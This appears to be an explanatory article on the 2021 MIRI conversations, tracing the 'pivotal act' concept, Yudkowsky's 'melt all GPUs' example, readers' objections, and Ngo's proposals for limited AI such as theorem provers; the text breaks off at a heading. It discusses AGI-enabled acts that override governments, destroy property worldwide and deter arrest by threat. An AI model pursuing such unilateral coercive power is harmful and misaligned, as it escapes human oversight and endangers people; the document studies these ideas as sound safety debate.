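# Pivotal acts and the "melt all GPUs" example in the 2021 MIRI conversations

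## What were the 2021 conversations, and what did "pivotal act" mean in them?

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are a series of chat logs and a few essays in which AI researchers argue about how hard it will be to build very capable AI systems without disaster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, organised the talks in the autumn of 2021 and began publishing them that November. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute in 2000, held that the first people to build artificial general intelligence would have to use it for one decisive protective action, a "pivotal act", and that nobody was close to being able to do this safely. Several other participants thought that weaker AI systems or ordinary politics might provide enough protection.

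### Who took part, and when

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI and previously at DeepMind, debated Yudkowsky in most of the logs on this subject. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director at the time, moderated. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI and had just founded the Alignment Research Center, debated Yudkowsky mostly on how fast AI would progress. Rohin Shah of DeepMind, who also wrote a newsletter summarising alignment research, joined for the final log. Other participants included Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on catastrophic risks, commented, as did Beth Barnes and MIRI's Rob Bensinger. These people took AI risk seriously. Even Shah, the most optimistic participant in the last log, agreed with Yudkowsky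 that high-impact plans require a dangerous kind of reasoning and that people will build systems capable of it.

The talks ran on Discord, a chat service, in channels that MIRI made for them. A session lasted about ninety minutes, with a break and often a second half, while spectators posted comments. Soares kept time, suggested where to go next, and in one session offered to "beep" whenever a claim became too vague. Between sessions, Ngo wrote summaries in a shared document and Yudkowsky corrected them in the margin. According to the preface to the first log by Ngo and Yudkowsky, the editors prepared the logs for publication by fixing typos and a few confusing sentences and moving some messages next to the ones they answered. They removed nothing of substance except the names of people who preferred not to appear. In *2021 MIRI Conversations*, Bensinger takes responsibility for the editing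 and posting and credits Matthew Graves with much of the formatting.

The first session took place on 5 September 2021 and the last exchanges on 27 November. According to MIRI's newsletter of 1 March 2022, the whole series was out as of 28 February, and the main participants were about to answer readers' questions. The dates matter for judging the predictions because the language model the debaters argue over is GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, and ChatGPT was still a year away.

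About half a dozen of the logs are relevant to pivotal acts, judging by the dates and summaries in MIRI's index of the series. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the idea from the start and throughout their sessions of 5 to 12 September. On 14 September Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky's notion of "consequentialism" (selecting actions by their predicted outcomes) helps predict what an AI capable of a pivotal act would be like. Soares tried to sharpen that criticism a few days later. On 25 September Ngo gave his own view that AI trained for narrow purposes would surpass humans in many kinds of scientific research, and he, Shulman and Yudkowsky discussed scenarios in which the United States and China coordinate.

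Ngo and Yudkowsky finished their exchange on 4 October with a session on scientific reasoning, whose test case was the kind of thinking needed to invent nanotechnology. The closing log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), combines emails and chat from 6 to 14 November and opens with Shah's attempt to summarise the whole Ngo–Yudkowsky debate. Christiano's logs matter less here, though his expectation of gradual progress implies a longer period in which people could use moderately capable AI systems.

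### The working vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and act across about as wide a range of domains as humans, or wider. The debaters disagreed about how much danger the term implies. Ngo pointed out to Shah and Yudkowsky that humans are general intelligences too, so some AGIs could not destroy the world. He wanted to discuss what people could do with these weaker systems. Yudkowsky, however, guessed that less than five years would pass between AGI of roughly human ability and AGI that would destroy the world if somebody ran it on more hardware.

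Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers intend, including when it is very capable. In these logs, alignment is a matter of degree. Yudkowsky asked the first developers to align their system well enough to do one task without killing everybody, and not to scale it past the point where their methods fail.

A crux is a belief that, if a person changed it, would also change their conclusion. The debaters use the word often because they were trying to find each other's cruxes. About 15 minutes into the first session, Ngo suggested discussing the act "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can". Yudkowsky answered that this would already need extreme levels of alignment, and Ngo called that point a crux for him.

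Yudkowsky thought that every act strong enough to qualify as pivotal fell outside the Overton window, the range of proposals that people can discuss in public without others dismissing them as unthinkable. This is part of why he used a stand-in, "melt all GPUs", in which self-replicating machines destroy the world's AI chips. He said he did not plan to carry it out.

The acute risk period is the time when some actor could build an AI that destroys the world and nothing reliably prevents it. A careful developer does not end this period by building a safe AGI, because a careless developer may build an unsafe one a few months later. Most of what is distinctive in Yudkowsky's position follows from this concern.

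### From a feat in the logs to a definition

Yudkowsky set out the reasoning nine minutes into the first session. In the best case, he said, only a very few actors have AGI for three months to two years, and they choose not to scale it to the point where it destroys the world. After that, too many people have the code, and one of them scales it that far. Someone therefore has to use the interval to prevent later projects from destroying the world. He inferred that this requires an AGI, because if people could do it unaided, they could do it now, and he knew of no such act. The inference could be wrong if he overlooked an alternative, and he qualified it with "so far as I can tell".

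In the dialogues, a pivotal act is an action taken with an early AGI that stops later AGI projects from destroying the world. Developers should want the least dangerous action that achieves this. But safety and effectiveness conflict, because a weaker AI is safer but can do less about everybody else's projects. Yudkowsky joked that he could build a perfectly safe rock for anybody who knew how to save the world with one.

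The phrase "pivotal act" is older than the conversations. According to the LessWrong post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, Yudkowsky wrote it up in 2015 on Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which he wrote many entries on alignment. The post's writer began to hear the term only in 2020 and saw it spread quickly once the conversations came out. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines it as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". Yudkowsky called it a *guarded* term, meaning one defined narrowly on purpose because people will be tempted to stretch it.

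One temptation he had in mind involves money. Suppose a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for "AI safety". An applicant would rather write a paper on self-driving lorries and unemployment, which is easy to finish, and can always argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries race to build AI. Even if each link holds, the paper is only one of thousands of small contributions to a large pool of good things, and the guarded definition exists to exclude such contributions.

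The same page illustrates the threshold with a card game. A dealer turns over cards until an ace appears. Aces stand for superintelligences, with red ones good and black ones fatal. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. So is a card that permanently stops aces from appearing, provided the result is good. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, because the game goes on much as before. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann Hypothesis are not pivotal for the same reason. The page lists a unified world government with a powerful regime for monitoring dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

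The page's example of a clear success is an AI that copies fifty human researchers into software and runs them 10,000 times faster than real time, so that a century of thinking takes under four days. The copies would still have to solve alignment and might fail, but they could work without hurry while everyone else raced. The term is therefore a little broader in the encyclopedia than in the chat logs. Speeding up fifty researchers does not itself stop a rival laboratory, but it counts because it greatly improves the odds of winning. Yudkowsky's account on 5 September focuses on preventing the rival's AGI from ending the world.

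### The revision of 16 November 2021

Until the first log appeared, the page used "pivotal" for both good and bad events. A pivotal event was one that decisively settled a win or a loss, and the first example listed was a misaligned AI taking over the universe. Readers of the log, like most alignment researchers, were using the word only for good events. On 16 November 2021, a participant in the comment thread checked with Yudkowsky and rewrote the page to match. "Pivotal act" now covers only good actions that upset the gameboard, Yudkowsky's metaphor for changing the whole strategic situation. "Existential catastrophe" covers the bad events, and "astronomically significant event" covers both.

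The change matters because the answer to a question such as "how hard is the easiest pivotal act?" depends heavily on whether destroying the world counts, since that looks much easier than saving it. The old usage reflected Yudkowsky's view that an AI strong enough to save the world is also strong enough to end it, an idea the revised page keeps under another name.

The revision did not settle how long an effect must last. When a reader proposed dropping a nuclear weapon on every chip factory on earth, another participant said this would not be a pivotal act, because within a generation people would rebuild the factories or find algorithms that run on old hardware. The reader disagreed, arguing that if AI were going to kill everyone within two years, ten more years would multiply the time left for alignment research many times over. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* takes the strict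 view and argues against using the term for anything that delays AGI by some years or decades. A reply under that post offers a sensible middle position, in which a delay qualifies if it comes with a second plan and lasts long enough to complete it.

Another reader of the first log made the more basic complaint that Yudkowsky kept saying "pivotal act" without defining it, when he should have been explaining why intelligence would bring an urge to act in the world. The complaint is half right. Yudkowsky describes the act and its purpose before he first uses the phrase, but he gives no formal definition there, and a newcomer could easily miss that it is a technical term.

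A commenter who defended him replied that the term marks how capable an AI has to be before its dangers matter in practice. If AI systems begin to pursue goals in the physical world only at a level of ability far above what a pivotal act needs, developers can build a system strong enough for the act and stop there. If systems begin to do so at or below the level the act needs, developers must already know how to align any AI strong enough to help. Soares had proposed nearly this as the crux during the break on 5 September, asking whether systems capable of a pivotal act would, without serious alignment effort, use their outputs to optimise the future. Ngo accepted it as a crux for the act of doing better alignment research and perhaps for some others, but not for all of them. So the two men disagreed about where the levels lie and about whether every useful act needs the same level of ability.

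### Cautions for readers of the logs

In November, after rereading the first log, Yudkowsky added a note to it. He had come with guesses about what Ngo's sticking point might be and things he wanted to say about them, while Ngo had come with questions. He admitted that the result looks evasive in places and that some answers appear only much later. Ngo told Yudkowsky in the first session that his intuitions about pivotal acts were not very specific, and he ended the session by saying that he should think more about which acts he would defend. He was working within a framing that he had not chosen and that he thought assumed doom by default.

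According to a second note, Yudkowsky did not want readers to report any point as his "main idea" or "primary argument". He preferred "Eliezer replied that" to "Eliezer's main reply is", because he fitted his answers to the person he was talking to, and because the first wording records what he said while the second guesses at what he thinks. Shah's draft summary broke this rule in its second sentence, and Yudkowsky objected by email. Shah accepted the correction but asked whether refuting the argument would change Yudkowsky's overall view, or whether it was one of several independent arguments, so that refuting it would change little. Readers could reasonably want to know this too, and the wording "he replied that" leaves it out.

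Yudkowsky's other corrections concern the strength of his claims. Ngo's summary of 8 September had him saying that alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky answered that this amounted to lying down and dying. When Ngo changed the phrase to "will be very far from adequate", he objected again to the word "will", since he was describing where current behaviour leads and people could behave otherwise. Ngo added "on our current trajectory", and Yudkowsky accepted that. Two months later, Shah wrote that catastrophe should be expected "unless we find a way to constrain the goals" of the AI's plans. Yudkowsky replaced this with catastrophe "by default", saying that he does not rule out huge sections of the solution space. He had told Ngo in the first session that his model of intelligence rules out very little, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future one could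 build almost any kind of mind. His pessimism was about what the first developers would manage on the first try, in the time they had.

Some everyday words also have special meanings in these conversations. Yudkowsky uses "miracle" as an exaggerated term for any development that goes better than his model expects. Shah reported that Yudkowsky found one of Ngo's proposals "plausible", but Yudkowsky had called it one of the more plausible *miracles*.

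The hardest gap to allow for is Yudkowsky's deliberate withholding of his ideas about how AGI will really work. When these came up in the October session with Ngo, he said that stating such a theory does the world a disservice if it is true, and that an argument resting on it is unsound if it is false. He asked Ngo to accept that learning almost any specifics would move Ngo's views in a predictable direction. Ngo replied that when he had looked into specifics, on how humans came to outstrip chimpanzees, they had moved him the other way.

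## Why did Yudkowsky choose "melt all GPUs" as his example?

Yudkowsky wanted an example of a pivotal act that he could discuss in public without appearing to plan it. He introduced the example on 5 September 2021, after Ngo asked what types of AI he had in mind when he called alignment difficult. In the same message, he argued that a pivotal act is necessary. The full message is in the log by Ngo and Yudkowsky.

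### From a short window to a necessary act

The argument starts from a window of three months to two years, which was Yudkowsky's favourable case. He assumed that people had overcome many other social difficulties, so that the few actors with AGI could agree on restraint. Without that assumption there might be no quiet period, and whether the leading group would stay so small is open to dispute.

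If the few who first have the code hold back, they only delay the danger, because anybody who gets the code later can turn up what Yudkowsky called its "intelligence dial". In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism that he published in 2022, he wrote that he saw no way for everybody to retreat to safe, weak problems. GPUs, the graphics processing units that train and run most large AI systems, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He estimated in the same list that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

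Yudkowsky concluded by elimination that an AGI was needed, because if people could stop the later projects unaided, they could already do so in 2021. His argument in the message leaves out two possibilities. First, people may become able to do things during those months that they could not do in 2021. For example, a government that has watched an AGI work may take the danger more seriously than one that has only read about it. Second, people have options between working unaided and using a superintelligence. They could use AI systems much stronger than those of 2021 but still too weak to end the world, and most of Ngo's proposals rely on such systems.

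Yudkowsky addressed the middle ground later, case by case. On 10 September Ngo wrote a summary of the debate, which he and Yudkowsky published with the chat. According to the summary, Yudkowsky replied that the acts which might realistically work need skills well above human level. He thought the gentler alternatives were either politically infeasible at the strength required or needed an AI that is superhumanly good at manipulating people. A reader can accept some of these judgements and reject others.

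Yudkowsky acknowledged that much depends on his not having found an alternative. In a comment on the same summary, he wrote that whenever he says he does not see how to do something, he labels this as his own ignorance. He added that being wrong about the difficulty is a major possible source of hope.

The choice of act matters for safety because it determines what the AI has to think about. Yudkowsky expected that 98% of the first workable alignment method would consist of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics that the developers don't need. The other 2% would let it think about one dangerous topic without devising a strategy that kills everybody. He considered engineering nanosystems (molecular-scale machines) lethally dangerous, but less so than writing AI code or modelling human psychology in great detail. This ranking helps explain why his example involves molecular machinery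 rather than persuasion.

### What the example was for

Yudkowsky's example in the message is to build self-replicating nanosystems that work in the open air and use them only to melt all GPUs. An AGI would design the machines, and the first batch would copy itself until there were enough to reach chips in every country, whether or not the owners and governments agreed. Whether an AI could produce such a design is a separate dispute.

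Yudkowsky used the example to convey how much power a pivotal act needs. Destroying all GPUs would stop every AI project, including those whose owners would never cooperate, whereas publishing a safety technique or shutting down one's own laboratory would leave the others running. In September 2021 he thought the example conveyed about the right level of power, but in his 2022 list he called it an overestimate of the power needed.

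The example also shows how far outside ordinary politics a sufficient act would be. No government could openly propose sending machines into other countries to destroy private property. Yudkowsky suspected that a sufficient act might be outside the Overton window even within effective altruism, a charitable movement that includes many of the people who fund and do AI safety work.

The example let Yudkowsky raise the unpleasant subject of pivotal acts and, if somebody responded with "How dare you?!", say that he did not actually plan to do it. In the comments under the published log, he wrote more bluntly that he talks about melting GPUs because it is unrealistic. When "children" become indignant at the prospect of doing anything other than letting the world end, he said, he can give them reassuring reasons why nobody would do this particular thing.

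Yudkowsky chose this example because he thought the act was a poor one to attempt. Self-replicating machines loose over the whole Earth would have to survive among bacteria, survey the planet, find the chips and avoid harming people or vital infrastructure. Developers would have to get all of this right in an environment they cannot control. In a later discussion of the example, another participant described an easier task, in which an AGI thinks about physics within one small volume of space, produces a few specific machines there and does not try to steer anything outside it. The participant thought this would still be astoundingly difficult, but far easier than tasks that require an AI to understand the wider world.

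Yudkowsky said he had another act in mind that was easier to align, but he did not name it. All he told Ngo about its politics was that it, too, was outside the Overton window.

### How much the machines would have to do

Several readers treated the example as an engineering proposal and looked for ways it could fail. One commenter on the first log answered that the act would be pivotal if the machines melted all GPU farms and also stopped anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. AGI development would then stay suspended until someone chose to lift the ban.

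One participant doubted that removing GPUs would be enough. CPUs can do much of the same work, and the participant recalled research from about five years earlier, probably by Intel staff with an interest in the result, in which a CPU farm was competitive with the GPUs of the time. Chip designers would also study the GPU-melting machines and design an AI chip without the features they detect. A robust version might therefore have to destroy many more kinds of chip, which would do more damage to supply chains and everything else that runs on computers. The participant accepted that a group with this much power could make further moves to keep its advantage.

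Another reader asked how a swarm of machines would recognise a computer, and what it would do about a computation spread over many small computers, as in SETI@home, which used volunteers' home computers to search for radio signals from alien life. The reader thought it would be fairly straightforward to set civilisation back a generation, but very hard to destroy some computers and spare others.

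In the comments on the 2022 list, one reader argued that the act was too weak. The reader expected governments to treat it as terrorism, jail the people responsible and let the industry rebuild, and thought work on AI safety might become taboo. Another participant replied by quoting Yudkowsky's description of a larger act, which meant burning all GPUs in clusters of more than four, preventing new clusters, and withstanding the governments and interest groups that would try to shut down the group responsible or build chip factories out of its reach. Yudkowsky wrote that this would save the world for an extended period.

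The other participant worked through the case with Iceland as the country responsible. Iceland would need to prevent other states from bombing its AGI project and continue destroying new GPUs until humanity decided what to do next. The attempt would fail if somebody bombed the servers or arrested the researchers. As a proof of concept, the participant suggested moving the team and its AGI to the Moon before melting any GPUs, but admitted that this was probably overkill.

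The commenter concluded that "melt the GPUs" describes the act very badly because it suggests a single event. That criticism is fair. Yudkowsky had in mind what amounts to lasting control over who may assemble a large computer, backed by the ability to withstand attack from any state. Someone who hears only the slogan will underestimate both how much the act would achieve and how much force it would take.

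The same commenter argued that a group able to do all this could set up a permanent security service against misaligned AI, so the example is no easier than solving most of the alignment problem. The other participant replied that the first aligned systems would barely be able to do a very limited set of tasks safely, and that even an extra month of work could turn success into failure. This reply supports Yudkowsky's preference for the smallest sufficient task. The commenter conceded that a narrow act would be easier if the AI could do it without modelling humans, but doubted that an AI could protect its makers from soldiers and missiles without understanding the people who send them.

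### The political problem he had not solved

A reader of the first log asked whether Yudkowsky expected a major government, or a coalition of governments, to back the team. Without that backing, the reader expected the nearest authority to arrest the team as soon as it acted, seize the AGI and force the researchers to use it for other purposes.

Yudkowsky replied that, on the unreasonable assumption that a team could make such machines work safely, it probably wouldn't be much harder to have them melt other things, or to credibly threaten to. The team could then deter whoever came to arrest it.

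He conceded that, even with the alignment problem assumed away, he did not see how anybody could realistically reach that position in anything like the current world. He could not imagine the owners of the big AI labs, or their home governments, knowingly going along with any deliberate pivotal act. He did expect them to accept people scaling up an AI until it destroyed the world, as long as nobody appeared to be doing it on purpose. The best he could imagine was Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, forming a secret team or making an emergency pact with Singapore's government. He thought this political problem was much less impossible than alignment, but wrote that he did not know how to solve it.

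The reader had not realised that Yudkowsky's idea of a pivotal act had a large political component, and suggested that he mention it more often, for instance in his encyclopedia entry on the term. The reader worried that a miracle might solve alignment but leave the political problem unsolved because nobody had worked on it.

The reader also doubted that Singapore would be much protection, because larger states would want to seize the AGI and a small government would face great legal and diplomatic pressure after destroying a lot of other people's valuable property. The reply was that Singapore would be a much less attractive target for threats if it had an ally that could find and melt arbitrary objects.

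The problem with this defence is that a team that survives because it can threaten governments has become a military power, and the outcome then depends on what its members do with that power after the chips are gone. Yudkowsky's original message was about stopping other projects and did not discuss who would control the machines afterwards. In the comments, he did say that the difficulty of a pivotal act includes whatever the people carrying it out must do to keep things from collapsing immediately afterwards. If so, developers should not choose an act by ease of alignment alone, and one that is somewhat harder to align but has a government's support could be the better choice.

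The same reader also asked Yudkowsky whether he had a plan for telling people who ought to know about the act he had not named, and whether that act had political problems similar to those of melting GPUs. The replies to the reader covered Singapore but neither of these questions. Yudkowsky had already partly answered the political one. He had told Ngo that the unnamed act was outside the Overton window "just like this is", and his doubts about laboratory owners and governments applied to every deliberate pivotal act. He did not publicly indicate how, or whether, he would pass the idea on.

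### Why not treat it like a self-driving car?

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, which also carried the log, asked why machines that melt GPUs should need much more alignment work than self-driving cars. The reader suggested that developers could train the machines to recognise GPUs with high accuracy and have them move by simple rules. They could also limit the materials the machines may use to copy themselves, or steer them by remote control. The reader asked what standard Yudkowsky had in mind, and whether it was no injuries and no damage to anything except GPUs.

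Somebody answered that the system to align is the AI that designs the machines, not the machines themselves. The reader accepted this but thought the task might still be manageable, because people could check the designs in simulations and isolated environments even if they could not have invented them. The AI would also need to know little beyond physics and chemistry, so it would not need to pursue goals of its own.

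The answer is sound but does not quite address Yudkowsky's reason, which was that the machines would have to operate in an open world full of complicated details. A better reply would combine the two points. Car makers can test a vehicle for years, watch it fail and recall it, and a faulty car does not make more faulty cars. With self-replicating machines, there may be no second attempt. The AI that designs them must therefore foresee the details, and people who could not have produced the design must judge whether it has done so honestly. Whether simulation and isolated testing would be enough for that judgement depends on what an AI must know to design such machines, and the reader's exchange ended before anyone discussed that.

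### What the argument loses without the real example

Yudkowsky told Ngo that developers should look for the easiest act that is strong enough, but the act he discussed in public was one that he said was not the easiest. The GPU example therefore gives only an upper limit on the difficulty of the easiest pivotal act, which could be much easier than melting all GPUs. A pessimist needs a reason to believe that even the easiest act demands more alignment than developers can achieve in the time available. Yudkowsky's reasons for this came from his other arguments, such as the claim that useful acts need skills well above human level. Readers who do not know the unnamed act cannot check whether it needs such skills, so they have to trust his estimate.

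His claim about politics has the same problem. One extreme act outside the Overton window cannot show that every sufficient act is outside it. Showing that would require going through the alternatives or giving a general reason why any act that stops all other projects must be unacceptable. Coercion is a plausible reason, since stopping a project against its owner's will requires it, but governments routinely and lawfully coerce people and companies, and some forms of coercion are well within ordinary politics.

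Yudkowsky's silence about the act he thought better also distorts the criticism. Readers spent their effort on objections about substitute chips and the arrest of the team. He could agree with all of them without being refuted, because he had said from the start that melting GPUs was a bad act. Meanwhile, nobody could find faults in his preferred act or begin preparing the political conditions it would need.

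Yudkowsky may have had good reasons not to name the act. A public plan to override every government would invite those governments to act first, and an explicit description might give others ideas. But he did not give these reasons in the exchange, and a reader cannot tell whether the act deserves secrecy or would merely have been embarrassing to defend.

The GPU example is a stand-in, but it still works as a test for other proposals. Someone who believes that a treaty, a monitoring scheme or a narrower AI could replace a pivotal act can ask, as participants in the GPU discussion had to, whether it would stop a project in a country that refuses to cooperate, keep working when people look for ways around it, and last until somebody solves alignment. Anyone who finds these requirements too strict disagrees with Yudkowsky about how quickly dangerous AI would spread to many actors, and a different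 example would not settle that disagreement.

### A less destructive example

In a later debate about whether people concerned with AI risk should plan for pivotal acts at all, one commenter proposed an alternative to melting GPUs. Developers would use an AGI to build high-fidelity emulations of human brains (software that reproduces how a particular person's brain works), then run thousands of copies of their best thinkers at very high speed. The copies could monitor AGI projects around the world and step in locally before one became dangerous, without destroying property on a large scale.

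The proposal resembles the fifty sped-up researchers in Yudkowsky's encyclopedia entry, except that the copies would watch other laboratories and intervene as well as use their extra time to solve alignment. The commenter liked the idea because it is less destructive and, more importantly, because the AGI may be easier to align. Human minds would do much of the thinking after the first step, so the AGI would not have to reason about governments or predict what people will do. The commenter also argued that people should look for more options of this sort, since few had been seriously analyzed.

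The AGI would still have the hard task of helping to scan a brain in enough detail to copy it and then supplying computers fast enough to run the copies. The scan could also be dangerous. Before its 2021 revision, Yudkowsky's entry included the example of a complete, detailed brain scan that reveals the algorithms of the cortex and quickly leads to an unaligned AI built on the same principles. The developers would need to keep such data from everyone else, including other projects that could use it to catch up.

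Emulation reduces the political difficulty but doesn't remove it. Intervening locally sounds milder than destroying GPUs worldwide, but if a laboratory refuses to stop, someone still has to stop it by force, possibly in a country that regards the intervention as an attack.

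## Could an AI that only proves theorems or analyses data do enough?

On 5 September 2021, Ngo asked Yudkowsky about three limited systems: a theorem prover, a system that analyses data from experiments it did not run, and an AI scientist that loses track of its work after a few days. Yudkowsky conceded a good deal about how safe they might be, but he did not see how any of them could stop somebody else's project from destroying the world.

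### Why Ngo expected skill without ambition

Ngo thought that people could build an AI that understands the world much better than humans do and is much less "agentic", by which he meant that it lacks large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them for long. He argued that understanding and ambition go together in humans because evolution shaped our brains to survive in a harsh environment and win power in a group, but did very little to shape them for science. Since taking over the world resembles taking over a tribe, he expected an AI to reach Einstein's level in science more easily than the same level at seizing power.

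He also pointed to the "genomic bottleneck". People inherit genes but none of the knowledge their parents acquired, so every child has to learn about the world from scratch. Without this pressure, Ngo said, individual humans would be much worse at unfamiliar tasks. Neural networks face no such pressure in training. Yudkowsky agreed with this account of humans, and Tallinn, who read the log the same night, counted the bottleneck among the things he had learned from it.

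Ngo's other evidence was GPT-3, which could do some reasoning tasks without showing much agency. He said he would have been significantly less optimistic if language models had been unable to reason until developers trained them to perform tasks in complex simulated environments.

Yudkowsky said GPT-3 was complicated. He saw it as a huge number of memorised shallow patterns interacting, and suspected that more layers alone would not turn it into a true AGI, for the same reason that it was not agentic. He also told Ngo that Ngo's estimates had a predictable bias, because people who don't know what proving theorems and manipulating people have in common will imagine them as further apart than they are. Ngo replied that people who don't know how abilities work also tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that somebody who had never heard of eyes and ears would expect any sentient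 creature to both see and hear. Since ignorance can bias estimates in either direction, it doesn't favour either man's view. Only a detailed account of how such abilities work could do that, and Yudkowsky said he had never had much luck explaining his.

### Red cars, blue cars and depth

Yudkowsky used a comparison with cars to explain why he expected abilities to come in bundles. Leaving blue cars out of the training, he argued, will not produce a system that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones, because the patterns that training finds for red cars are almost exactly the ones that blue cars need. A developer might produce a system that refuses to drive blue cars, but that takes extra work. Later in the session he added that a system could be dangerous without ever having driven a blue car, as long as the ability is there if its thinking ever turns that way.

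In the comparison, driving stands for searching for an input that leads to a high-scoring output. Yudkowsky thought that proving a theorem, chipping a flint handaxe and outwitting a rival all involve this kind of search. In 2008 he had debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training for many specific domains. Yudkowsky saw a hint to the contrary in humans, who have a visual cortex but no car-design cortex and still design cars. He told Ngo that GPT-3 had turned out to generalise more, with a simpler architecture, than even he had argued.

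The debaters called a system shallow if it recombines many memorised patterns, and deep if it uses general problem-solving patterns that carry over to new domains. When Ngo suggested an AI with only a shallow grasp of how to cause effects in the world, Yudkowsky proposed testing it on an example mildly outside its training data, which it should fail. He would have liked to say that GPT-4 might learn to multiply 27 by 18 and still be unable to find the area of a rectangle with those sides, but he acknowledged that Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, had already shown that the two abilities are closely related.

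Soares saw the disagreement as being about what shallow systems can achieve. In notes of 12 September, he wrote that he expected them to neither save nor destroy the world, and expected a "phase shift" once AI could make deeper plans. He admitted that GPT had surprised him. He guessed that Ngo might think the phase shift unlikely and expect shallow systems to do enough before it came.

The car comparison shows how a skill can develop without anybody asking for it. But it doesn't help us judge how far apart two skills are, because everybody already knows that paint has nothing to do with driving. Ngo claimed that modelling people has little to do with algebra, and the comparison applies only if he was wrong.

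### The theorem prover

Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's model of intelligence ruled out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. He imagined training it with one system that sets problems and another that solves them, and expected it could go far beyond human level without any goals about the world.

In the log published by Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky did not rule this out. He said that if somebody could perform a pivotal act with an AI that only proved theorems, without having to explain them to humans, that would immediately outrank every other line of research. He added that humanity would still be in danger, and that he would not know how to build such an AI without killing everybody.

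He then described a case in which the plan might work. In it, aliens will hand over an aligned superintelligence as soon as humans give them a machine-readable proof of the ABC Conjecture, a claim about the prime factors of whole numbers a, b and c where a + b = c, whose published proof many mathematicians do not accept. Developers could try to build a shallow mind that memorises many proof patterns by playing against itself, and rely on its broad memory and deep search to find the proof. He called this a "plausible though not certain road", but the theorem in his example was only mildly out of human reach.

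Human mathematics is full of goals, he said, because people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. An AI theorem prover would need some outer program to direct its search, as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's system that learned chess and Go by playing itself. But that program might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself, so a non-agentic superhuman prover of formal theorems would "plausibly be much easier" to build. He also thought that skill at theorem proving would be relatively slow to turn into the ability to take over the world, particularly if developers kept the search separate from the pattern recognition.

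Yudkowsky also conceded that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein mattered here, though he usually treats it as tiny on the scale of possible minds. He thought people could get some outputs from a village-idiot-level AGI trained only on domains like mathematics, and that this would "proooobably not destroy the world", provided that Ngo was right about what was going on inside it. He was more worried about an AGI at Einstein's level.

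These concessions cover less than Ngo was asking for. He was thinking of a mind that understands mathematics more deeply than humans do and perhaps understands nothing else, or only some other sciences. He said at once that he did not mean a shallow prover, and Yudkowsky never granted that the deeper kind of mind would be safe.

### Reading the results of somebody else's experiment

Theorem proving was only Ngo's clearest case, and he cared about solving scientific problems. Yudkowsky asked him to predict why that would be thornier. Ngo guessed that humans have to read and judge a scientific answer, whereas a computer can check a proof. Yudkowsky agreed and added two more differences. An AI doing science has to come up with hypotheses about the real world, so it must model that world. On many views of science, it also has to design experiments, which is a form of planning because it must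 look for a set-up whose consequences would distinguish one hypothesis from another.

Ngo thought that modelling the world comes in degrees, from some physics that is barely separable from mathematics to humans running around in bodies. He said that video and sound from a body the AI is steering differ greatly from a file of the latest Large Hadron Collider results. He thought an AI might become a scientist mostly from data like the collider results, and that it was very unlikely to acquire a model of itself by accident.

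Yudkowsky granted that limiting an AI to analysing observations it did not influence would remove an important part of the danger. He called this kind of science "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". For example, analysing data from a collider that the AI neither built nor ran would be a structural step down in danger from doing science or building a nanomachine.

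He still had two objections. The first was that training might produce an active scientist anyway, because that happened to be a simple internal solution to the problem. The second was to Ngo's view that a little reasoning about cause and effect is much safer than a lot. He thought what mattered was which mental abilities any amount of it requires, and compared this to making mRNA vaccines in the sixteenth century, when making one would not be much easier than making a great many.

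### A scientist that forgets

Ngo's last proposal was to train an AI to do experiments over a few hours or days. It would be very good at finding patterns in the results, but if run for a week or a month, it would forget what it was doing, much as GPT-3 lost coherence in long texts. He argued that long-term memory is a specific skill, and that an AI that never benefits from it in training will not acquire it.

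Yudkowsky had already listed a precaution like this. He said a developer should limit the attention window (the stretch of text a model can take into account at once) or some similar setting, and raise it slowly and no further than the task needs. He did not think that such precautions together make the problem safe. If anything inside the window carries traces of earlier events, the system can recover information that the limit was meant to exclude.

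He also doubted that the limit set by training would hold. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model from 2019, had trained with a window of about 380 tokens (word fragments) and then worked at about 4,000. Given that tenfold increase, he would not be surprised by a hundredfold one. Ngo was not surprised by the tenfold increase and would be a little surprised by a hundredfold one, though he assumed that it would happen eventually. With a tenfold increase, an AI trained on three-day tasks might stay coherent for a month, so developers would have to measure the limit rather than assume it.

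### Safety without a use

Yudkowsky made his joke about the perfectly safe rock at this point because he felt the discussion was circling back to what anybody would do with "the intelligence thus weakened". Taking abilities away from an AI is a way to make it safe, but taken to its limit, this method leaves something as useless as a rock.

He had given the same answer to each proposal, that he knew of no pivotal act that needed only the ability in question. A theorem prover helps only if a proof can save the world, which is why his example needed aliens who would pay for one. He could see no pivotal act that used only the ability to read collider data. One that needed only superb pattern recognition would be as good as one that needed only mathematics, but he knew of none. He did not put text prediction, which people had also suggested to him, in the same category. Much of the text records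 deep, goal-directed reasoning, so a system that predicts it well enough has acquired the general abilities that the plan was supposed to avoid.

Ngo said that alignment research was the only use he had suggested so far, and that he had not been specific about it. He expected people to use such systems first to create great wealth and useful scientific advances, in a world that took AGI much more seriously. That forecast is reasonable, but it does not include a way to stop a careless project.

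### What the two men expected of mathematics

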